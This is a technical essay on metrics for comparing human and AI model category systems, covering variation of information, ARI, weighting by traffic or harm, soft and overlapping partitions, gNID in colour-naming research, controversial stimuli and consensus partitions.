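The lenient model misses half of the harmful requests in both cases, but its VI is more than twenty times as high in the second. When harmful requests carry 1% of the weight, the model agrees with people on 99.5% of the weight, and its VI of 0.055 bits doesn't show how bad its misses are.

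The weights also change which model looks better. When harmful requests have 1% of the weight, the lenient model scores better than the strict one on VI and NMI, and the two are almost equal on ARI. At 50%, the strict model scores much better on all three. VI again ranks the model that flags nothing too high, placing it above the strict model at 1% and above the lenient one at weights above about 31%.

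### Choosing the weights

Weighting the data by deployment traffic is the natural choice for predicting how often users will run into a disagreement. If 1% of requests are harmful, they get 1% of the weight, so the score reflects average use. But traffic changes, and people who want harmful help can send more requests or reword them once they find that some get through. Traffic weights also give rare categories little influence on the score, even important ones such as requests about building weapons.

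Another option is to weight items by how often people encounter or talk about them. This suits a study of whether a model shares people's everyday categories. If the bat, the penguin and the dolphin each had a tenth of the weight given to every other animal, Model X's distance from people would fall from 1.623 to 0.411 bits. But the items people mention most probably also appeared most often in a model's training data, so this weighting may favour models by emphasising the items they handle best.

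Giving each human category the same total weight prevents large categories from dominating. When every request counts equally, the model without a weapons category has a higher ARI than the model that swaps coding and writing requests. With equal category weights, its ARI is 0.44 and the other model's is 0.92. These weights also make the human entropy H(A) equal to log₂ K for any K human categories, so studies with the same K are easier to compare. However, the weights depend on the human partition. If a second group of people draws the categories differently, the weights change too, so the two sets of scores aren't distances on the same scale.

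Weights can also reflect how bad a mistake is. If misfiling a harmful request is 99 times as bad as misfiling a harmless one, harmful requests at 1% of traffic get 50% of the weight, which gives the results in the lower half of the table. The number 99 is hard to justify. With more than two categories, one weight per item may not be enough, because filing a weapons request under chemistry homework could be worse than filing it under military history. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses a more flexible distance between two classification rules. For each input, it takes the largest possible difference between the penalties for the two rules' answers, then averages over inputs. This distance requires matched category names and a penalty for every kind of mistake.

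Labatut wanted mistakes about central members of a group to count more than mistakes about marginal ones. In a small network with two communities, one grouping misplaces a well-connected member and another misplaces a peripheral member. The ordinary ARI is 0.60 for both. Weighting members by their connections within their own community lowers the first grouping's score to 0.44 and raises the second's to 0.75. Weighting animals in a similar way would make moving the robin out of the birds a bigger mistake than moving the penguin out.

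Sensible weights can still have odd effects. Labatut tried them on the results of eight algorithms for five artificial networks of 25,000 points each. The weighted ARI raised the Louvain algorithm into a tie for first place, although its groups were structured rather differently from the reference, and Labatut could not explain why. The weighted NMI gave a more believable ranking. To compare people with a model, we would report the distances under both traffic weights and equal category weights, since a large gap between the two distances suggests that the disagreements are concentrated in rare or common categories.

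### Reweighting a sample

A researcher can reuse one sample for different sets of weights. If the sampling picked item x with probability s(x) and the item's new weight is p(x), multiplying its count by p(x)/s(x) and rescaling the total to 1 gives an estimate for the new weights. The estimate has extra variance when a few items have most of the weight.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests from traffic includes ten harmful ones, and the model misses five. Giving the ten harmful requests half of the total weight makes the sample about as informative as 40 equally weighted requests, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an item's weight. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With these weights, this model's ARI is the square of the share of harmful requests it catches, so the ARI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.66. With 500 harmful requests and 250 misses,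 the range would be 0.21 to 0.30.

A sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests is therefore much better for the equally weighted score, but it isn't ideal for the traffic-weighted one. Even if the model flags none of the 500 harmless requests, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. Because harmless requests make up 99% of traffic, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the missed harmful requests. The best sample depends on which score matters most. A bootstrap interval, computed by redrawing the sample many times, shows whether the sample was large enough.

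Reweighting can't help with items that had no chance of entering the sample, because s(x) is zero and there is nothing to multiply.

### Zero distance between different rules

As the weights of the bat, the penguin and the dolphin shrink toward zero, Model X's VI approaches zero. When those weights are zero, the VI is exactly zero, and Model X scores the same as a perfect copy of the human partition, even though Model X would still feed the bat if told to feed the birds.

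When every item on a finite list has positive weight, two partitions have a VI of zero only if they are identical, so VI is a true metric.

But people and models can also sort things that aren't on the list. A rule that assigns every possible request to a group partitions a much larger set, and most requests in that set may have probability zero in a given test. Two rules that differ only on those requests are at distance zero. The distance is therefore a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality but can be zero between different rules.

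Rokhlin's *Lectures on the Entropy Theory of Measure-Preserving Transformations* (1967) shows that VI is a metric on partitions with finite entropy if we treat partitions as the same whenever they are equal "mod 0", meaning everywhere except on a set of probability zero. Srivastava and Khare's *Conditional entropy and Rokhlin metric* (1999) proves, in a more general setting than ordinary partitions, that the distance is a pseudometric. It then obtains a metric, called the Rokhlin metric, by treating partitions as the same whenever they refine each other up to probability zero.

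Rokhlin calls neglecting sets of measure zero the most important principle of measure theory. Neglecting them is safe in Rokhlin's work, which studies how a system evolves under a fixed probability measure, so a set with probability zero never matters. For AI models, the probabilities usually come from whichever test set a researcher had. An input with probability zero in the test set may be common after release, so rules that differ only on inputs with probability zero ("equal mod 0") shouldn't count as the same.

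### Disagreement in learning theory

Learning theory has a simpler distance with the same weakness. For two rules h and h′ that use the same category names, the disagreement is the probability that they give different answers:

ρ(h, h′) = P[h(X) ≠ h′(X)].

*A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) notes that if h is the correct rule, this distance is the error rate of h′ on new inputs. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) defines both this distance and a cruder measure, the difference between the two rules' error rates, which is zero for any two equally accurate rules. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time may still disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

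In practice, researchers can only calculate the disagreement on a sample. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a dataset's points on which two rules disagree. This definition gives every input outside the dataset weight zero, so it is normal for different rules to be at distance zero in a test. If a model matches people perfectly on a benchmark, many other rules also match people on the benchmark but differ elsewhere.

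A small positive distance has a related limitation, since it measures how much two rules disagree but doesn't show which inputs they disagree on. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes n rules that each make a mistake on a different one of n equally likely inputs. Each rule is at distance 1/n from the correct one, but for every input, one of the rules is wrong. Similarly, a developer could release 100 versions of a model that each agree with people on 99% of requests, and every request could still be misclassified by one of the versions.

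### How a change of distribution raises the distance

If the new distribution makes no input more than c times as likely as before, the disagreement can grow by at most a factor of c. A disagreement rate of 0.1% could rise to 10% if some inputs became 100 times as common. If an input goes from probability zero to any positive probability, no finite c exists, and even a disagreement of zero under the old distribution does not limit the disagreement under the new one.

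Model X's VI depends heavily on how the animals are weighted. It is zero without the bat, the penguin and the dolphin, 1.623 bits with all twelve animals weighted equally, and 2 bits if each of the three has as much weight as the other three members of its human group combined. If only those three animals have weight, VI is also zero, because people and Model X both put them in three different groups and VI doesn't depend on which groups those are. The disagreement ρ would be 100% in that case, once someone had matched the group names. A score that doesn't use names can reveal a misplaced animal only if the sample also includes ordinary members of the groups.

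Anyone who knows the miss rates and false-alarm rates can calculate the scores for any share of harmful requests without new data. The upper and lower halves of the table of harmful requests, for example, come from the same rates. This works as long as the requests within each category stay the same. If harmful requests start to arrive in another language or with new slang, the miss rate may change, and the model needs a test on the new kind of request.

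### Differences that remain at distance zero

Other differences can leave the distance at zero even when every possible input has positive weight, so changing the weights won't reveal them.

In the simplest case, only the names of the categories differ. *On Information (pseudo) Metric* (2021) notes that the information distance is zero between variables that differ only by a relabelling of their values. A model could therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones exactly as people do, refuse the harmless ones, and still have a VI of zero from the human partition. VI doesn't measure what the model does with each group, so someone has to check that separately.

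People and a model can also form the same groups for different reasons. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the type of camera used. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could match people's answers on the usual photographs without using anything about the animals. Its groups would differ from people's once the test included a phone picture of a lion, which it would classify as a pet. If two mechanisms produced the same groups for every possible input, no sorting test could distinguish them, and a researcher would have to look inside the model.

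A partition also doesn't record which members of a category are most typical. People and a model could agree on which animals are birds, but people might consider the robin the best example while the model favours the penguin. Shani and colleagues found that most models agreed only weakly with people about typicality.

Mistakes with very different consequences can also get equal scores. If harmless and harmful requests have equal weight, a model that lets through half of the harmful requests has the same VI, ARI and NMI as a model that flags half of the harmless ones. Hussain and Meilă (2014), in *Graph-sensitive Indices for Comparing Clusterings*, propose two indices that also account for where the points lie, including a version of VI that uses each point's neighbours. These could distinguish moving a borderline item from moving a central one, but they would need reliable information about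 which items are neighbours.

### Searching for disagreements

More items from the same source are an inefficient way to find rare disagreements. If two models each match the reference answers on 99% of a test, they can disagree with each other on 2% of it at most. Golan and colleagues therefore create what they call controversial stimuli, images that two models classify differently and with confidence. In the simplest version of their method, an image x gets the score

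min { p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) },

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that the first model assigns to category a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that the second assigns to b. Taking the smaller of the two means that an image scores highly only if both models are confident. A computer then adjusts the image to raise the score, until for example one model sees a 7 and the other a 3.

The search doesn't need a correct answer, because the models give incompatible answers and a person's response must count against at least one of them. Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 such images of digits, along with 100 ordinary ones. A generative model, which learns what the images of each digit look like, best predicted the responses. Models that learn only to tell digits apart did worse, and pairs of them often produced images that meant nothing to people. None of the models fully explained the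 human responses.

An unrecognizable image can show that a model is overconfident, but it tells us little about where people place the boundary between two categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided such images by searching only among those that a pretrained image generator can produce. Their method needs the classifiers' probabilities but not access to their internal workings, so it can also test models available only through an online interface.

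The experiment used 1,008 images, each made so that two classifiers from a set of four would put it in different categories. All four had been trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the two classifiers' categories. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to test it. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choice on those images 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed about an image, the classifiers' match rate stayed close to 50%.

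Part of this result follows from the design. On each image, exactly one of the two classifiers can match a person's choice, so the four classifiers' average score had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorize as one of the classifiers does, that classifier scored about 86%. No classifier came close to that score in the real data, so all four draw boundaries that differ markedly from people's.

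Seventeen other classifiers of the same kind, which played no part in creating the images, give a fairer measure of the gap. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Neither figure applies to ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected the images for causing disagreement between classifiers.

The same caution applies to all searches of this type. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compares six versions of a neural network by how well they predict which faces people find similar. Controversial pairs of faces identified a best version, while random and systematically chosen pairs did not. The paper uses accuracy on the controversial pairs to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

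Ideally, Golan and colleagues would have chosen the images whose answers were expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, but they considered this too difficult for complex image models. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) applies this criterion, known as expected information gain, in a system called Auto-Psych. The system chooses the items that best separate its candidate models of human behaviour, uses AI agents to write and run the experiment, and develops new candidates from the results.

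For text, a simpler search would often be enough. A researcher could have two language models sort a large pool of real requests, then ask people to label only the requests the models sort differently. This takes little effort and needs no human labels in advance. It misses requests that both models put in the same wrong category, so people would also need to label a random sample of the rest. The researcher can then combine the two sets, weighting each by the share of the pool it represents. Calculating VI on the disputed requests alone would be a mistake, as in the example of the three misplaced animals.

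### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose people and a model have ten matched categories, and they agree on all 3,000 requests drawn independently from traffic. The true disagreement rate e may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.1%, so we can say with 95% confidence that e is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a quick approximation of this upper bound.

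Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on VI. Someone who knows the model's category can work out the human one by learning whether the two match and, if they don't, which of the other K − 1 categories is right. So

H(A|B) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) + e log₂ (K − 1).

With e at 0.1% and K at 10, the right-hand side is 0.0114 + 0.0032 = 0.0146 bits. The same limit holds for H(B|A), so VI is at most about 0.03 bits. If some requests then become 100 times as common, e could reach 10%, and the limit on VI would be 1.57 bits.

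This works only if the draws are independent. Three thousand variations on a few dozen templates contain far less information than as many independent draws, and items found by searching for disagreements don't count as random draws. The categories also have to be matched using other data, or the sample will help create the agreement it is supposed to test.

Even a random sample with no disagreements can miss a serious fault in a rare category. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and the model misses half of those, the overall disagreement rate is 0.05%, and a random sample of 3,000 requests would contain no disagreements 22% of the time. A sample of 300 harmful requests with no misses is stronger evidence, because it puts the miss rate itself below about 1%. To find 300 harmful requests by random sampling, people would have to label around 300,000 requests. A filter would find them faster,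 but the 1% limit would then apply only to the kinds of harmful request that the filter catches.

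## Graded, overlapping and nested categories

The measures described so far require every item to be in exactly one group, but people's categories often don't meet this requirement. People may disagree about whether a bat is a bird, which makes its membership graded. Categories can also overlap, as when a tomato is both a fruit and a vegetable, or nest, as when every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal.

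### What the likeliest group leaves out

Suppose 55% of people put the bat with the furry animals and 45% put it with the birds, while everyone agrees about the other eleven animals. The usual method puts each item in its most likely group, which gives the human partition from the running example. A model that puts the bat with the birds is 0.571 bits from the human partition by variation of information (VI). A model that puts the dog with the birds is also 0.571 bits away, although no one groups them that way.

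We can keep the shares instead of rounding them. In a soft partition, each item has a probability of being in each group. If a(i|x) is the share of people who put item x in group i, b(j|x) is the model's probability of putting it in group j, and p(x) is the item's weight, the cells of the overlap table become

pᵢⱼ = Σₓ p(x) a(i|x) b(j|x).

The entropies follow from these cells as before. However, VI then has a serious flaw as a distance between systems of categories.

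### A positive distance from itself

In a language with names for two colours that come up equally often, speakers might use the usual name for each colour 90% of the time and the other name 10% of the time. Two speakers who name the same colour independently then choose the same word with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Given one speaker's word, identifying the other's takes another 0.680 bits on average. The same is true in reverse, so the VI is 1.36 bits, even though both people speak the same language in the same way.

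The 1.36 bits correctly measure how poorly one speaker's word predicts another's, but a distance between two systems should be zero when the systems are identical. With soft partitions, VI also counts the inconsistency within each system, so it can give a better score to a model that is more decisive than people are. This table shows the effect for the bat, using the 55% and 45% shares.

| Model | VI, likeliest groups | VI, shares kept | gNID |
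|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the bat 55% to 45%, as people do | 0 | 0.446 | 0 |
| Always puts the bat with the furry animals | 0 | 0.344 | 0.111 |
| Always puts the bat with the birds | 0.571 | 0.392 | 0.118 |
| Puts the dog with the birds | 0.571 | 0.882 | 0.276 |

Keeping the shares penalizes misplacing the dog much more than misplacing the bat, which is correct. But VI gives the model that matches people exactly a worse score than either model that is certain about the bat. The measure in the last column avoids this problem.

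### Generalized normalized information distance

The last column is the generalized normalized information distance, or gNID. It adapts the normalized information distance that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for ordinary partitions, replacing each entropy with the information that one draw from a system gives about a second, independent draw from the same system:

gNID(A,B) = 1 − I(A;B) / max(I(A;A′), I(B;B′)).

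Here A′ and B′ are the second draws from A and B. In the two-colour language, one speaker's word gives 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits of information about another's. When we compare the language with itself, the numerator and denominator are both 0.320, so gNID is zero. The ordinary version would divide by the full entropy of 1 bit and give 0.680. For a partition without graded members, a second draw always matches the first, so I(A;A′) = H(A) and the two versions are the same.

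gNID is sensitive to how consistent the naming is. If speakers of another language use the same usual names only 60% of the time, the gNID between the two languages is 0.94, although putting each colour in its likeliest group would make them identical. A model that always uses the usual name has a gNID of 0.47 from the 90% language. A model that gives only one answer per item therefore can't reach zero in this example, however well it chooses.

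gNID isn't a true distance, because it can fall below zero when naming is very vague. Imagine two languages that mostly use one general word for both colours. The first also has a special word for the dark colour and the second has one for the light colour, but speakers use them only 20% of the time when they apply. The two languages share 0.0161 bits, while two draws from either language share only 0.0073 bits, so gNID is about −1.2. Real naming systems are rarely this vague, but a researcher should check the consistency of both systems before treating a low score as a close match.

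### Human languages and efficient systems

Most work with gNID concerns colour names, because the World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies name the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analysed these languages and American English. They tested whether languages balance a simple vocabulary against a listener's ability to work out which colour the speaker means, measuring both in bits. For each possible balance, a computer can find an artificial naming system that is as efficient as possible.

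The researchers matched each language with the efficient system that best fitted its own balance. The average gNID was 0.18 for languages left out of the estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour. When the researchers instead measured simplicity by the number of common colour words, the average was 0.47. The efficient systems also have soft boundaries, so keeping the naming shares lets the comparison cover colours that people name inconsistently.

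*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) later applied the same method to names for 192 household containers, collected from 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 bilinguals. For monolingual speakers, the gNID from the matching efficient system was 0.11 in both Dutch and French. Shuffling the containers among the naming patterns 10,000 times for each language gave an average gNID of 0.59 for Dutch and 0.56 for French.

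The shuffled scores are well below 1, so a gNID of 0.5 on this task would be weak evidence of agreement. Like the ordinary version, gNID isn't corrected for chance, so researchers should report a shuffled baseline with it.

The 2019 study also looked at animal names, but the available data were too coarse for such a detailed comparison. It used a hierarchy that the anthropologist Cecil Brown proposed from 144 languages, in which words for fish, birds and snakes appear before a word for mammals. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that a sequence of efficient systems, each more detailed than the last, captured some of these broad tendencies.

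### Efficient systems that do not resemble human ones

An efficient set of categories isn't necessarily human-like, so a researcher still needs human data to test whether a model's categories resemble people's. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) show this in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. They generated 800 artificial colour systems with 3 to 10 categories by choosing random central colours and letting each category fade with distance from its centre. These systems tended to be more efficient than human languages of similar complexity, but 38% of them had a gNID above 0.29 from even the closest language in the survey.

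The 38% figure depends on the cut-off, which the researchers took from three pairs they used as examples of dissimilar systems. But the conclusion that many efficient systems are unlike human ones doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The dissimilar systems then served as starting points for a neural network simulation in the same study. In each generation, a network learned colour names from examples produced by the previous generation, then adjusted them while playing a communication game with a partner. The mean gNID to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency improved slightly. Learning alone often produced systems that were too simple, while communication alone produced some more complex than any in the survey.

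These results help explain an earlier finding in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021). The networks developed colour names that were about as efficient as human ones but divided the colours somewhat differently. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that limiting the complexity of such communication brought it closer to human languages.

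### Colour names in language models

Nobody seems to have applied gNID to the colour names of large language models. In the closest study, *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to name the 330 chips using 14 English colour terms. They scored agreement with English speakers as 1 minus the ordinary normalized information distance, using one label per chip from each model.

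Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system, but many models did not, including Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally matched English more closely. Some models that matched English poorly had categories resembling those of other languages in the survey, so a low score against English doesn't show that a model's categories are unlike any human ones. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

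The models' agreement with English also depended on how the colours were presented. Most prompts described each colour by its red, green and blue values. When Imel and Zaslavsky instead used coordinates designed to match human colour perception, even the best models agreed less well with English. Showing larger models a patch of the colour didn't improve their naming, and sometimes made it worse.

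In a second experiment, each model learned made-up colour words from a few examples, labelled all the chips, and passed some of its labels on as examples for the next round. The naming systems started out random and became more efficient and more like those of human languages. Only Gemini 2.0 produced systems across the full range of complexity seen in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended with simpler ones.

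The English naming score uses one label per chip, so it can't show whether a model is unsure about the same colours as people are. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, point out that a colour can reasonably be called either purple or magenta, which a single-label partition ignores. Imel and Zaslavsky already calculated the probability of each allowed term for the open-weight models. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 would give a soft partition for gNID.

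A model's probabilities differ in meaning from the shares of people who choose each category. If 60% of people say "purple", each of them may be completely certain, whereas a model's 60% describes the likely answers of one system. Training and sampling settings can also make a model's answers more or less varied without moving its category boundaries. Since gNID penalizes differences in consistency, calculating the score at several sampling settings is useful.

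*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process images and text may also name the same colour differently on different objects. Their names match people's well for typical colours but diverge for less typical ones. A test with only plain, typical colours would therefore make the models look more human-like than they are.

### Items in several groups

Graded membership differs from overlap. A person who thinks the bat belongs equally with the furry animals and the birds may be certain of both memberships. Assigning the bat half to each category would wrongly treat that overlap as uncertainty.

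The omega index, which Linda Collins and Clyde Dent proposed in 1988, handles overlap by counting how many groups each pair of items shares. Two sortings agree on a pair if the counts are equal. The index then corrects the proportion of pairs on which they agree for chance, as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) does. For ordinary partitions, the two indices are identical.

Suppose people put the bat in both groups. A model that puts it only with the furry animals has an omega index of 0.857, and one that puts it only with the birds scores 0.894. The second model scores higher because it keeps the bat with four of its seven companions instead of three. If the first model also put the dog with the birds, its score would fall to 0.612. The weakness of the omega index is that it gives no partial credit. If two animals share three groups in people's grouping and two in the model's, the pair counts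 as a complete disagreement, just as it would if they shared none in the model's grouping.

Fuzzy Rand indices extend pair counting to graded membership by letting a pair be partly together. In a version by Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues, two items are more together the more similar their memberships are. With the 55% and 45% shares, people's categories give the dog and the bat a togetherness of 0.55, and the bat and the robin 0.45. The index is 1 minus the average difference between people's togetherness values and the model's over all pairs. A model that puts the bat with the furry animals scores 0.952, and one that puts it with the birds scores 0.942.

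This version of the fuzzy Rand index gives identical soft partitions a perfect score because it compares memberships directly, without treating them as random draws. Some other versions don't give identical soft partitions a perfect score, which is also a problem with VI. The basic index also isn't corrected for chance, and most pairs are easy to agree on.

Element-centric similarity, which Alexander Gates and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores each item separately. The dog's score comes from a random walk that starts at the dog, picks one of the dog's groups, moves to a random member of that group and repeats from there, occasionally jumping back to the dog. The share of time the walk spends at each animal describes the dog's place in the sorting. The dog's score depends on how much these shares differ between the people's sorting and the model's, and the overall similarity is the average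 score for all the animals.

For ordinary partitions, an item's score simplifies to the number of members shared by its human group and its model group, divided by the size of the larger group. Model S scores 0.500, Model L 0.667 and Model X 0.625. The scores for single animals are more informative because they show which animals are out of place. In Model X, the dog scores 0.75 and the bat only 0.25. The measure isn't corrected for chance, and putting every animal in one group still scores 0.333.

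When groups overlap, the walker can get from the dog to the robin through the bat, which makes the dog and the robin slightly related even though they share no group. This makes sense in a social network, where a person may link two circles of friends. It is less clearly right for categories, because an unusual animal like the bat shouldn't necessarily make all the other mammals more like birds.

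### Comparing whole hierarchies

Human and model categories can be compared at several fixed levels if the two hierarchies have corresponding levels. Otherwise, a measure has to compare the two trees as a whole. Element-centric similarity can do this by using a random walk that moves between items through their shared groups at every level. A parameter controls whether broad or narrow groups get more weight.

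Hierarchical mutual information, introduced by Juan Perotti and colleagues in 2015, compares two trees from the top down. It calculates the mutual information between the first splits, then adds the information shared by the next splits within each overlap, weighted by the number of items there. Suppose people first separate sea animals from the rest, then divide the rest into furry animals and birds. A model first separates furry animals, then divides the rest into birds and sea animals. Both end with the same three groups, but the hierarchical score is only 0.252 of a possible 1.585 bits. The measure is therefore useful when the higher levels matter but misleading when only the final groups do. An extra level in one tree can also lower the score, because later splits then fall at different levels in the two trees.

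### Testing a model's confusions against a human hierarchy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's behaviour fits a human hierarchy, without requiring the model to have a hierarchy of its own. It measures the model's uncertainty at each level of the human hierarchy by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to specific answers. If a model splits its probability between oak and maple, for example, the total for tree may still be high.

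The main score, abstraction match, is the fall in entropy from one level of the hierarchy to the next. If a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three kinds of tree, the entropy is 1.371 bits. At the level of "trees" it falls to zero, so the hierarchy accounts for all of the confusion. If the three answers came from unrelated categories, the entropy would stay at 1.371 bits. The probabilities and accuracy are the same in both cases, but confusion between kinds of tree is much more human-like.

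Boggust and colleagues tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader categories. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the five classes as "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty. Most of its mistakes were more serious than confusion within a category. It was confident of a single class or broader category in nearly half of all cases, but these contained only 18% of its errors. In about half of its errors, it spread its probability across at least four unrelated concepts.

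These percentages need a baseline, because merging classes never raises entropy. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes would lose 35% of its entropy when moving to 20 equal categories, even if the categories were random. The 74% for people is well above this, but a score near 35% could mean very little. Repeating the calculation with shuffled hierarchies would give a proper comparison.

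A poor match can also result from flaws in the hierarchy. In one image, the classifier's prediction was split between a shark, a whale and a dolphin. The hierarchy puts sharks with the fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so this counts as confusion between categories. The people in our running example also grouped the dolphin with the shark. CIFAR-100 also divides vehicles into two rather arbitrary categories because each category must contain exactly five classes.

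The researchers also applied the method to older language models, using WordNet, a database of word meanings. An existing test compared one specific answer with one general answer, and BERT-large preferred the specific one for 42% of questions about locations. When the researchers included all the more specific and more general words in WordNet's hierarchy, the figure rose to 97%. The sets of specific and general words can differ in size, which may affect the result, but the gap shows that conclusions about a model's preferred level of specificity can depend heavily on which words the test includes.

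### When the extra work is worthwhile

If nearly everyone agrees about nearly every item, an ordinary partition is enough. Researchers can check this quickly by moving the borderline items to their second most likely group and recalculating the scores. If the ranking of the models stays the same, soft measures are unlikely to change the conclusion. If the ranking changes, as it would for two models that differ only on the bat, the researcher should keep the shares.

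When people and the model use the same category names, a direct comparison is simpler than gNID. For each item, we can add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and halve the total, then average the results over all items. The languages that use the usual name 90% and 60% of the time differ by 0.30 on this measure, which is easier to interpret than a gNID of 0.94. gNID is most useful when the names don't match and there are enough answers to estimate the shares. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 25 words per colour from each network, which gives a standard error of 6 percentage points for a true share of 90%.

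When people and the model use the same names for overlapping categories, it is often best to compare each category separately by checking whether both include the item. For example, finding out whether a model treats a tomato as a vegetable doesn't require an omega index. The omega index and element-centric similarity are better for free sortings in which people put items in several groups. A whole-tree measure is worth using only if the higher levels affect how people or a system will use the categories.

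## Comparing with disagreement among people and estimating error

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.5 between people and a model is a poor score if people agree with one another at 0.9, and a good one if they agree at only 0.5. Interpreting a human–model score therefore requires a person–person score computed with the same measure on the same items.

To measure disagreement among people, a researcher scores every pair of people and averages the scores, then scores the model against each person and averages those. Comparing the model's average with each person's average score against the others shows where the model falls in the human range. A model that agrees more closely with people, on average, than 10 out of 50 people do is less typical than most of them but still within that range.

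### Individuals and the pooled partition

Many studies compare the model only with a pooled human partition, which can give a very different answer from comparing it with each person's partition. Suppose the human partition of the twelve animals comes from three people. One put the bat with the birds, one put the penguin with the sea animals, and one put the dolphin with the furry animals, but they agreed about everything else. At least two of the three people support each placement in the pooled partition, although none of them produced that partition.

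| Sorting | ARI with the pooled partition | Average ARI with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three people | 0.737 | 0.483 |
| Model L | 0.522 | 0.392 |
| Model S | 0.421 | 0.304 |
| Model X | 0.3125 | 0.512 |

Model X is last against the pooled partition but first against individuals, where it even scores higher than the people do with each other. Each of its three odd placements matches what one person did, so it differs from everyone on only two animals, just as they differ from one another. But nobody made all three odd placements at once, and only the comparison with the pooled partition shows this. (Variation of information, or VI, also moves Model X ahead of Model S for individuals, but keeps Model L first.)

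We would report comparisons with both the pooled partition, which is the better reference for how a group divides things, and individual people, who are the better reference for whether a model's sorting could pass for one person's. In the pooled comparison, people have an unfair advantage over the model because their own sortings helped to create the reference. A researcher can remove this advantage by leaving out one person at a time, pooling the rest, and scoring both that person and the model against the result.

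The average over individuals is also biased, towards partitions in the middle of the group. The pooled partition would average 0.737 with the three people, far above any individual's average. A model that scores above the person–person average may therefore be more typical than most people, which doesn't make it more human.

Both averages can also obscure groups of participants who sort differently. If half of the participants sort animals by habitat and half by body covering, a model could match one half perfectly and still have a mediocre average. *Determination of the consensus partition and cluster analysis of subjects* (Courcoux, Faye and Qannari, 2014) uses the ARI between sorters to divide them into segments. Each segment can then have its own reference partition.

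### Building a consensus partition

One way to pool people's sortings is to cluster a matrix of how often they put each pair of items together. A more direct way is to look for the consensus partition, which has the smallest total distance to all the sorters' partitions. Guénoche (2012), in *Sur le consensus en catégorisation libre*, measures distance by the number of pairs on which two partitions disagree. If T of m people put a pair together, joining that pair in the consensus adds T − m/2 to the consensus partition's score, so joining it improves the score only if more than half of the people put the pair together.

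Finding the best partition is hard because majorities on different pairs can contradict each other, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Guénoche's method starts with every item in its own group and merges groups as long as the score improves. It then moves single items to better groups, and repeats this step after random swaps. In simulations, it found the best partition about 80% of the time and came very close in the rest.

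In Guénoche's example, 17 musicians each sorted 16 extracts of music into between three and nine groups, with a median of five. The consensus has eleven groups, seven of them containing a single extract, so it is finer than any musician's sorting. This is because a majority of the musicians grouped together only 6 of the 120 pairs. They grouped different extracts, and the consensus separates almost everything they disagreed about. A model that made five groups would look too coarse against this reference, even though five is typical for the musicians.

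The published sortings allow a check with the ARI. Adding up the pair counts for all 136 pairs of musicians before applying the formula gives 0.17. The same calculation between the consensus and the musicians gives 0.23. A coarser partition does better, with 0.33:

1, 5 / 2, 10 / 4, 11 / 9, 12 / 3, 6, 13, 16 / 7, 8, 14, 15

It has six groups, close to what the musicians made. A consensus that minimizes one distance can therefore be a poor summary by another measure, so it makes sense to build the consensus with the measure that will later be used to score the model. Courcoux and colleagues recommend the ARI for sorting data. The documentation of *ConsensusPartition function* (2017), a software tool for this task, also describes the simpler option of using the sorting of whichever participant is closest to all the others, which ensures that at least one person actually produced the reference.

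### When the model beats people at matching the labels

For each of its four English sorting tasks, *HUME* scored its two annotators and 13 embedding models against the labels that came with the data, using the V-measure, a form of normalized mutual information.

| Items | ARI between the annotators | Annotators' V-measures | Best model's V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about cities | 0.91 | 95.2%, 100% | 100% |
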